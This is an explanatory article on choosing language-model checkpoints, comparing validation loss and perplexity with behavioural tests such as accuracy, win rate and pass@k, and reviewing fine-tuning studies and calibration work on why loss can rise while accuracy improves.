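# When validation loss and behavioural tests disagree about the best checkpoint

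## What is a checkpoint, and what does validation loss measure?

A checkpoint is a copy of a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point during training. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and the developer usually chooses one to release or train further. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) calls this choice checkpoint selection.

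Developers usually choose a checkpoint by its validation loss, which measures how well the checkpoint predicts text held back from training. They can instead have each checkpoint answer questions, write code or respond to harmful requests, and score the results. The two methods can favour different checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint determines how the finished model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests, so it affects safety as well as performance.

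### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens.

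In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The resulting model predicts text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same token-by-token loss on example prompts paired with good responses.

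Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict these judgments, and its score serves as the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the aim as optimising this stand-in for human preferences while keeping the model being trained close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem several times and a program rewards the attempts that pass a check, such as a correct final answer in mathematics.

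*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete sequence of this kind for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the model with 32 billion parameters (weights) on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then trained it in two shorter stages, first on text rich in mathematics, code and question answering and then on long documents, before applying SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the processors used to train such models, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Post-training, meaning everything from SFT onwards, took about nine of those days.

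### Why a run leaves many checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints first of all so that they can resume a run after a failure. A run that lasts weeks will meet hardware failures, and without a recent checkpoint it would have to start again. Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers software library, explains in *Trainer features* that resuming a run restores the weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that computes each adjustment to the weights), the schedule for the size of the adjustments and the state of the random number generator. Each later stage of training also starts from a checkpoint of the stage before it. Researchers use intermediate checkpoints to study how a model changes, and Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs.

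The number of checkpoints depends on the saving interval, which developers count in updates. An update is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* is a save every 500 updates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the earlier OLMo 2 model, used intervals of 1,000 updates in SFT, 500 in DPO and 200 in reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues, whose SFT runs were short, saved every 25 updates and at the end, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. Pretraining can produce far more. The large Olmo 3 model processed about 8 million tokens per update, so its 5.5 trillion tokens took more than 600,000 updates, and even a save every 1,000 updates would leave over 600 checkpoints. Developers also tend to run the later stages several times with different settings, and each run produces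 its own checkpoints.

### Validation loss and perplexity

Take a held-out text of $N$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The validation loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Validation loss here means token-mean negative log-likelihood, which many authors call cross-entropy. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61.

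Perplexity is the exponential of the same average:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it rises whenever the loss rises. The two measures therefore rank checkpoints in the same order, and a developer can use either one for selection.

In SFT, the sum usually covers only the response, with the prompt as context. Chang and colleagues add up the terms for every response token in the validation set and divide by the total number of tokens, so a long response counts for more than a short one.

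A fair ranking of checkpoints has to score all of them on the same text in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends heavily on how a model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The checkpoints of one run normally share a tokenizer, so this problem mostly affects comparisons between different models. Perplexity also depends on the amount of context. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the same GPT-2 model scores 19.44 on a text cut into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlap, because the overlap gives most tokens more preceding text.

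### A four-token example

Suppose that a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and that the reference response is "Canberra, not Sydney". Treat this as four tokens, and let a checkpoint assign the following made-up probabilities:

| Context given to the model | Reference token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | Canberra | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| the prompt, then "Canberra" | , | 0.50 | 0.693 |
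| the prompt, then "Canberra," | not | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| the prompt, then "Canberra, not" | Sydney | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The last column adds up to 1.938. Dividing by four gives a loss of 0.484 and a perplexity of about 1.62. The average gives the comma the same weight as the name of the city.

The left-hand column contains the reference text throughout. Jurafsky and Martin describe this method, called teacher forcing, as always giving the model the correct history instead of its own best guess from the previous step. Teacher forcing lets developers score every position of a known text, but it doesn't show what happens when the model must continue from its own words.

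For example, suppose the checkpoint gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.50 as the first token. Greedy decoding would then start with "Sydney" and continue from that error, perhaps producing "Sydney, not Melbourne". The loss reflects that "Canberra" received only 0.40, but it has no term for anything that follows "Sydney", so it cannot distinguish a checkpoint that would correct itself from one that would defend the mistake. The 0.90 in the last row is for a context that greedy decoding would never reach. This matters little in a four-token answer, but in a long calculation, or a task in which the model operates a computer, an early mistake can change every later step.

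Validation loss measures only the probability of the reference wording, so it also leaves out the probability of other good answers, such as "It's Canberra".

### Behavioural metrics and what they cost

A behavioural metric scores what the model generates or does. Six of them matter for the comparison with validation loss:

| Metric | What it counts | What it takes to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | Share of questions for which the generated answer equals the reference answer | One generated answer per question, and a reference answer for each |
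| Judged win rate | Share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to a rival response | One generated response per prompt, plus a judgment by a person or another model |
| Agent success | Share of multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program, that end in the required state | Many model calls per task, a working software environment and a checker for each task |
| Pass@k | Probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds | At least k attempts per task, each with a check |
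| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the model declines | One generated response per request, and a way to recognise refusals |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts to get round the model's safeguards that produce the forbidden output | A collection of attacks, often several tries per request, and a judgment of each output |

Exact match is the simplest test to run. Chang and colleagues generate an answer greedily, normalise it to remove trivial differences in form, and compare it with the reference. Multiple-choice tests take even less compute because the answer is a single letter. MMLU, a common one, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

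Pass@k needs a little arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Since nobody knows $p$, evaluators usually make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ successes and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all fail. With two successes in twenty attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 0.76, although only one attempt in ten succeeds. Evaluators average these estimates over all tasks.

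A refusal rate means little unless we know what the requests were. Developers want a high rate on harmful requests and a low rate on harmless ones that sound alarming, so they need two sets of prompts. An attack success rate also depends on the attacker. A fixed list of attacks is easy to reuse on every checkpoint, but an attacker who adapts to the model has to start again with each one.

Most of the computing time in behavioural tests goes to generating responses. A model can score a whole segment of known text in one pass, because every token of the context is already there. Generating a response of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes, which have to run one after another. Ettinger and colleagues note that evaluation takes up a larger share of computing resources in post-training, partly because reasoning models produce such long responses. For their 32-billion-parameter model, 36 hours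 of SFT runs were followed by about 12 hours of evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

### Ranking checkpoints and stopping a run

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways developers use validation scores. In post-hoc selection, the run goes to its planned end, and the developer then picks the checkpoint with the best score. In early stopping, the developer also uses the score to decide when to end the run. Under the common rule, training stops after a set number of consecutive checks without improvement, called the patience, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. The version in Hugging Face's *Callbacks* also lets the user set a minimum size for an improvement, so that a negligible gain does not prolong the run.

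For example, suppose the validation loss at successive checks is 2.10, 1.95, 1.90, 1.92, 1.91 and 1.93. With a patience of three, the run stops after the sixth check and the developer keeps the third checkpoint. Had training continued, the loss might have fallen to 1.85 at the seventh check. A developer using post-hoc selection would have chosen that checkpoint, but early stopping ends the run before it is saved. A misleading score can therefore do more damage when used to stop training than when used to rank checkpoints, because a developer who has finished the run and kept the checkpoints can rank them again by another measure.

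### Why loss became the default

The strongest argument for validation loss is that, in pretraining and SFT, it is the training objective computed on text outside the training set. If the loss keeps falling on the training text while it rises on the held-out text, the model is overfitting, meaning that it is fitting peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Accuracy would be hard to use as the objective because the optimiser needs a quantity that changes gradually with the weights to determine which direction to move them, and as Apicella and colleagues point out, accuracy does not change this way. Developers therefore train on a differentiable substitute such as cross-entropy, and it is natural to keep monitoring it.

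Loss also takes little compute to measure, for the reasons above, and on pretraining text it needs no questions, answer keys or judges. It changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. If further training raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.40 to 0.45, with "Sydney" still more likely, the loss in the example would fall from 0.484 to 0.455, but the greedy answer would still be wrong and its accuracy would remain zero.

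Validation loss and behavioural tests also differ in how noisy they are. A test of 500 questions gives 500 right-or-wrong results. At 50% accuracy the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two checkpoints could easily be chance. A validation text can supply millions of measurements, each on a continuous scale. They are not independent, since neighbouring tokens share a context, but their average is still usually much steadier than a test score. Ettinger and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they chose measures for their small trial models, which may score no better than guessing on hard tests. They used a measure related to validation loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes.

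The case for choosing a checkpoint by validation loss is weaker outside pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training and reinforcement learning optimise other quantities, so the loss on a reference text is just one measurement among others.

Common software reflects the habit. In Hugging Face's library, a user who asks for the best checkpoint at the end of a run without naming a metric gets the one with the lowest validation loss. That option is off by default, so a user who changes no settings ends up with the final weights. Keeping the final checkpoint is also a selection rule, and it needs no validation data.

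## How often do loss and task performance pick different checkpoints?

When SFT makes several passes (epochs) through the same examples, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is usually not the one with the best task performance. In published multi-epoch runs, validation loss typically reaches its lowest point after one or two epochs and then rises, while task scores keep improving for several more epochs or stay level. The two measures agree much better across single-epoch runs with different settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights).

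Nobody has measured how often loss and task performance disagree in general. Most of the evidence comes from teams that were building something else and mentioned the disagreement to explain how they chose their checkpoints. Teams that found the two in agreement had less reason to report it, so counting these reports would overstate how often they disagree. Chang and colleagues compared selection methods over 75 runs, but a later section covers that work because it mainly concerns how much is gained by using a behavioural test.

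### Early reports from instruction tuning

Reports of this disagreement go back at least to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Validation loss worsened after the first epoch of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but further epochs improved both human ratings and the scores of a reward model, which predicts such ratings. The team therefore chose its SFT model by reward-model score.

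Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw the same pattern with far less data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. During training, they measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the model's responses from 1 to 6. Perplexity worsened while graded quality improved. The team chose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

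The two measurements covered different material, which weakens the comparison. Stack Exchange supplied only 400 of the 1,000 training examples, and the test prompts came from Reddit and the authors. Perplexity may have risen because the model was moving away from the style of Stack Exchange answers rather than getting worse at predicting good answers to the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues could not check this directly because neither the development nor the test prompts had reference responses.

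### A complete record of one run

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) published both loss and task performance for every epoch of a run in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*. Their method has GPT-4-Turbo write prompts and responses that combine randomly chosen skills, such as critical thinking and knowledge of literature. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 of these examples for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each.

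They computed each checkpoint's loss on 100 held-out examples from the same dataset. They also had a judge model compare the checkpoint's responses to those 100 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's responses. They then ran all 15 checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test in which the same judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a strong reference model. The win rates below include a correction for the judge's preference for longer responses.

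| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 28.2 | 26.2 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5 | 28.8 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

The loss was lowest at epoch 2, and that checkpoint won 16.5% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. The checkpoint with the highest held-out win rate, from epoch 11, won 29.77%, although its loss was nearly twice as high. The loss and the held-out win rate were measured on the same 100 examples, so the objection to the LIMA comparison does not apply here.

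By epoch 4 the loss was only 0.05 above its minimum, but the AlpacaEval win rate had risen by nearly ten points, which was most of the 13-point gap. A developer who treated small differences in loss as ties and kept the latest of the tied checkpoints would have gained most of the improvement in win rate without running a behavioural test.

The run is weaker evidence that the test on 100 prompts found the best checkpoint. From epoch 5 onwards, every checkpoint had an AlpacaEval win rate between 28.1% and 30.8%, and with 805 prompts, chance could explain much of that range. Over epochs 10 to 12, the held-out win rate rose from 39.5% to 52.8% and then fell to 42.8%, while the AlpacaEval win rate changed by less than two percentage points. The final checkpoint scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval than the one Kaur and colleagues chose.

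Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar gap when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, an older synthetic instruction dataset. Perplexity was lowest after the first epoch, at 2.90, when the model's AlpacaEval win rate was 5.93%. After the sixth epoch, perplexity had more than doubled to 6.67, but the win rate had risen to 11.61%.

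### Eleven runs of a search agent

Judged win rates depend partly on the judge's taste. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, provides evidence from a task with correct answers. The model answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and could run up to four searches before answering.

The team fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to imitate complete demonstrations by a much larger one. They made four training sets from 1,000 questions, with one, two, three or four demonstrations of each question. They trained on each set in separate runs of three, five and seven epochs, for 12 runs in total. They computed validation loss on the larger model's demonstrations for 818 other tasks, and after every epoch they had the small model attempt 3,000 development questions once each.

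Of the 12 runs, 11 had a recorded loss curve, and in 10 of those the checkpoint with the lowest loss came from the first epoch. The checkpoint with the most correct answers always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

These score gaps are probably a little too large, because the team compared the loss-chosen checkpoint with the best of several noisy scores, which tends to be high partly by luck. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 points either way. Comparing epochs fixed in advance avoids this bias. In the published scores, the third-epoch checkpoint beat the first-epoch checkpoint in all 12 runs, by 1.6 to 6.3 points, so luck in picking the winner cannot explain the disagreement.

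However, the 11 runs share the same model, training questions and development questions, so they are not independent evidence. A result of 10 in 11 shows that the pattern is stable in this setting, but it does not mean that loss fails in 91% of fine-tuning runs.

The team also trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. In all 15 runs, which lasted eight epochs each, the checkpoint with the highest success rate came between the fifth and eighth epochs. The team did not report loss curves for these runs. The training problems for a set of command-line tasks had no automatic checker, so the team could not select checkpoints by success and kept the final one from every run.

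### When lower loss goes with better performance

The strongest contrary evidence comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, a company that runs models for businesses, and used data from four customer tasks to test whether validation loss is a sound basis for choosing between training settings.

They compared 224 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples from one of the four tasks. The runs differed in learning rate, in batch size (the number of examples used for each update) and in whether they adjusted all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For each finished model, they computed the loss on 200 held-out examples and had a judge model score its responses to the same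 examples.

They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the ranking by loss matched the ranking by judged score. A correlation of -1 means that a lower loss always accompanies a higher score, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was negative for both models and both methods, ranging from -0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to -0.88 for LoRA on the same model.

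O'Neill and colleagues conclude that selection by loss is sound when the model, dataset and fine-tuning method stay fixed. Their results support this for telling good settings from bad ones. The learning rates varied at least thirtyfold, and a run with a badly chosen rate is likely to do poorly on both measures. The evidence is weaker for choosing among reasonable settings. Two of the 16 task-level comparisons did not fit the general pattern, and in these, eight runs had nearly the same loss and the correlation was about zero. A correlation also does not show how many points of judged performance a developer would lose by keeping the run with the lowest loss.

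The relationship was weaker across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, but received lower scores from the judges. The families' different tokenizers may explain part of this mismatch. A comparison of two optimisers avoids that problem. On all four tasks, Muon reached a loss equal to or slightly below that of AdamW, the usual optimiser, but the judged scores were about the same.

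The same team got a different result when they varied the number of epochs. They trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs on the same four tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, but the judged score did not fall. In their account of the experiment, O'Neill and colleagues write that the score held or rose through eight epochs, and they warn against stopping a run based on loss alone. In their summary, however, they write that the score did not improve. A roughly flat curve with small gains on some tasks would fit both descriptions.

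If the score really is flat, choosing by loss doesn't hurt task performance. But for the search agent and Instruct-SkillMix, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was clearly worse at what the developers had trained it to do.

### What later checkpoints lose

A late checkpoint can match an early one on the task it was fine-tuned for and still be worse at following other instructions. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Accuracy fell with more epochs in about half of their cases. The largest drop they report was from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight, for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the customer-support task.

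The pattern persisted in a follow-up with more data (10,000 and 15,000 examples). IFEval accuracy fell between the first and fourth epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.15. Each checkpoint was tested on only 50 IFEval prompts, so the individual results are noisy, but the direction is fairly consistent. In this setting, a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have ended up with a better overall model than one who chose by the judged score, even though the loss does not measure instruction-following on other tasks.

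Repetition may not be the only cause of the decline. In most of the team's runs, the learning rate shrank towards the end of training. When they repeated one eight-epoch run with a constant learning rate, IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39, with almost the same validation loss. Long exposure to a high learning rate therefore seems to cause some of the decline, although this was a single run.

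Ruan and colleagues make a broader case against late checkpoints. They use the term "over-memorization" for when a model has memorised its training data so thoroughly that its perplexity on test solutions is high, though its accuracy remains good. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B for ten epochs on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured accuracy on the final answer and perplexity on the whole reference solution.

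They then applied both selection rules to the same runs, which used LoRA and a variant called PiSSA. The familiar tests in the table below are GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks the training problems come from. The unfamiliar tests are other collections of mathematics and science questions.

| Method | Chosen by | Epoch | Accuracy on familiar tests (%) | Accuracy on unfamiliar tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
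| LoRA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 51.70 | 70.56 |
| LoRA | Validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00 | 67.88 |
| PiSSA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 48.45 | 65.46 |
| PiSSA | Validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40 | 65.52 |

Choosing checkpoints by perplexity instead of accuracy lowered scores on the familiar tests by 1.3 points with LoRA and 2.95 with PiSSA. On the unfamiliar tests, it raised scores by 2.7 points with LoRA but did not raise them with PiSSA. Only the LoRA results in the table therefore support the claim that selecting by accuracy harms generalisation. With both methods, the checkpoint that did best on the unfamiliar tests came from the first epoch, and neither rule selected it.

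Ruan and colleagues compared the third and tenth epochs of a LoRA run. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.6% to 76.4%, although perplexity was about four and a half times as high at the later checkpoint. They then added a harmless opening sentence to the prompts, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." Averaged over four such sentences, accuracy was 74.1% for the earlier checkpoint and 72.4% for the later one. The later checkpoint was also more overconfident, and an attacker could more easily tell which examples had been in its training data, which is a privacy risk when the data are confidential.

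The evidence is firmer on diversity than on robustness, where the 1.7-point difference comes from one run and could be partly chance. For three base models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, later checkpoints gave more similar responses when sampled several times on the same question. This matters for pass@k. With three or more attempts per problem, the earlier LLaMA checkpoint was more likely to produce at least one correct answer, even though the later one did slightly better with a single attempt.

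Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity stays within a set range. They also averaged the weight changes from the third and tenth epochs. The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, and its average score on the unfamiliar tests was higher than that of either original checkpoint. Combining two checkpoints from a run can therefore sometimes give better results than choosing one of them.

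The model could reach the same accuracy with lower perplexity. The team trained another version with an objective that gave less weight to tokens the model already predicted confidently. After ten epochs, this version had the same 76.4% accuracy on GSM8K with less than half the perplexity, and it scored 2.8 points higher on the unfamiliar tests. This suggests that rising perplexity can accompany a loss of generality that accuracy on familiar problems does not reveal.

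Late training does not damage every other ability. After fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples, the Instruct-SkillMix model scored 58.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, down from 58.6%, and 36.5% on GSM8K, down from 38.0%. Its training data also covered a wide range of instructions. The customer tasks were narrow, so training on them gave the model no practice in general instruction-following and did nothing to preserve it.

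### Which differences could explain the conflict

The studies differ in what the researchers varied, where the reference responses came from and how they scored behaviour.

| Study | What varied | Reference responses | Behavioural metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Epochs | Stack Exchange answers by many writers | Helpfulness grade | Quality rose as perplexity rose |
| Kaur and colleagues | Epochs | Written by GPT-4-Turbo | Judged win rate | Loss-chosen checkpoint 13.3 points lower |
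| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | Epochs | Demonstrations by a larger model | Correct answers | Loss-chosen checkpoint 2.1 to 6.7 points lower |
| Ruan and colleagues | Epochs | Synthetic worked solutions | Correct answers | Loss-chosen checkpoint 1.3 to 2.95 points lower on familiar tests, level or better on unfamiliar ones |
| O'Neill and colleagues, settings | Learning rate and batch size, one epoch each | Revised until they passed the task's judge | Score from the same judge | Lower loss went with higher scores |
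| O'Neill and colleagues, epochs | Separate runs of one to eight epochs | Revised until they passed the task's judge | Score from the same judge, and IFEval | Task score flat or rising, IFEval often falling |

The number of epochs is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. In the two experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, loss tracked the judged score when the settings changed, but stopped tracking it when training continued past two epochs. The quality of the references and the choice of judge can't explain this difference, because both experiments used the same datasets, judges and main models.

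It is unclear which part of the difference matters. All the runs that compared settings made a single pass through the data, so none reached the stage at which validation loss rises with repetition. Loss might rank learning rates just as well among eight-epoch runs, or it might fail there too. O'Neill and colleagues used one chosen learning rate for each model and task in their epoch experiment, so their results don't show which is true.

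The learning rate also affects when the disagreement begins. Ruan and colleagues found that a high rate made perplexity rise within a few epochs. With a rate ten times lower, perplexity on GSM8K still reached 16 after 20 epochs, while accuracy stayed above 70%. Two studies that train for the same number of epochs at different learning rates can therefore reach different stages of the disagreement.

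The search-agent results do not support the idea that late checkpoints do better only because the learning rate has fallen by then. If that were the reason, a checkpoint from early in a long run, when updates are still large, should do worse than the final checkpoint of a short run, which has had time to settle. The third-epoch checkpoints of the four seven-epoch runs averaged 51.7% accuracy while their learning rate was still high, and the final checkpoints of the four three-epoch runs averaged 51.4%.

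The consistency of the references could also matter, but this is a guess. The Baseten team built its training data by having a model draft responses and revise them using an evaluator's criticism until they passed. The same evaluator later judged the fine-tuned models. A model that comes closer to these references comes closer to text the judge has already approved, which should make loss a better guide than it would be with answers from many writers. No study in the table varied only the consistency of the references, and loss and judged score still diverged in the epoch experiment, where the references were consistent.

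Whether a test covers the trained task matters more than the type of metric it uses. Studies that tested models on something close to the training task found that later checkpoints were better or equal, while earlier ones did better on IFEval and some of the unfamiliar mathematics tests. Later checkpoints did better than the loss predicted under human ratings, judged win rates and counts of correct answers.

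Results may also differ between studies because an epoch can contain very different amounts of training. With one demonstration per question, the search agent received only 46 updates in its first epoch, and that checkpoint trailed the best one by 5.2 to 6.7 points. With four demonstrations per question, an epoch contained about four times as many updates, and the gap was 1.7 to 3.9 points. The gap was large in the Instruct-SkillMix run, where loss was lowest after about 125 updates, and small on familiar tests in the mathematics runs, where loss was lowest after more than 1,500. When a model has received few updates, its loss may reach the minimum before it has finished learning how to do the task. But the runs with more updates per epoch also had more examples, and no study separated the two.

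## Why can the loss rise while accuracy improves?

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, while validation loss also depends on how confident the model is. If further training corrects a few answers but makes the model much more confident in the ones it still gets wrong, accuracy improves and the loss rises. Repeated passes through a small training set tend to have this effect, so growing confidence is a likely cause of the rising loss in many multi-epoch fine-tuning runs.

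### Two checkpoints, ten questions

Suppose that two checkpoints answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers. Checkpoint A gets seven right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%. Checkpoint B gets eight right and always gives its chosen answer 99%. Their losses are

$$L_A = -(0.7\ln 0.70 + 0.3\ln 0.30) = 0.611$$

$$L_B = -(0.8\ln 0.99 + 0.2\ln 0.01) = 0.929$$

B is more accurate, but its loss is about 50% higher. Its two mistakes account for 99% of that loss, because B assigned the correct answer a probability of only 1% in each case. A checkpoint this confident would need to get about 87% of its answers right to match A's loss.

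The loss from a confident mistake has no upper limit. If B gave the same answers with 99.9% confidence, its loss would be 1.38 and its accuracy would still be 80%. A few examples can therefore account for most of the average loss. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small group of examples with extremely large losses raised validation loss while accuracy held steady or improved.

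### Temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). On the ten questions, checkpoint A is calibrated and checkpoint B is overconfident.

Temperature scaling corrects this kind of overconfidence with a single number, $T$. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by $T$ before the conversion:

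$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it. The temperature setting used in sampling does the same thing, but here the developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. Changing $T$ does not change the order of the options, so greedy answers and their accuracy stay the same.

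With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by $T$. A confidence of 99% has log-odds of $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60$, and 80% has log-odds of $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$. A temperature of $4.60/1.39$, or about 3.3, therefore lowers B's confidence from 99% to 80%, which matches its accuracy.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Best temperature | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
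| A | 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 1.0 | 0.611 |
| B | 80% | 99% | 0.929 | 3.3 | 0.500 |

Rescaling would lead a developer who compares losses to keep B instead of A, even though it changes neither checkpoint's answers.

### Why longer training makes a model overconfident

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Test error and test loss both dropped at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell. The loss then began to rise while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. For a network of this design, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.7 percentage points, and temperature scaling reduced it to about one point.

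One explanation is that even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. The extra confidence carries over to new examples, including those it gets wrong.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens in a simpler case. They studied a linear classifier, which multiplies the input features by a vector of weights and uses the sign of the result to choose between two classes. They assumed that the training data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such weights leaves every classification unchanged and makes every prediction more confident, so the training loss can always fall further. Under gradient descent, the weights after $t$ updates are

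$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ gives the boundary farthest from its nearest training examples, and $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ is a remainder that grows much more slowly than $\log t$, if at all.

The direction of the weights determines the boundary between the classes, and their length determines the model's confidence. The training loss shrinks as $1/t$, but the direction approaches its limit only as about $1/\log t$. The boundary can therefore still be moving, and often improving, long after the training loss is close to zero. Meanwhile the weights keep getting longer, so if the final boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to $\log t$, and eventually the total validation loss does too.

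Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories:

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

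"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" advises developers to decide when to stop by watching the validation error, not the validation loss. However, nearly all the improvement in validation error in the paper's table came by epoch 400. Over the next 3,600 epochs, the loss rose by another 0.41 while the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A rising loss therefore does not show that accuracy is still improving by a useful amount.

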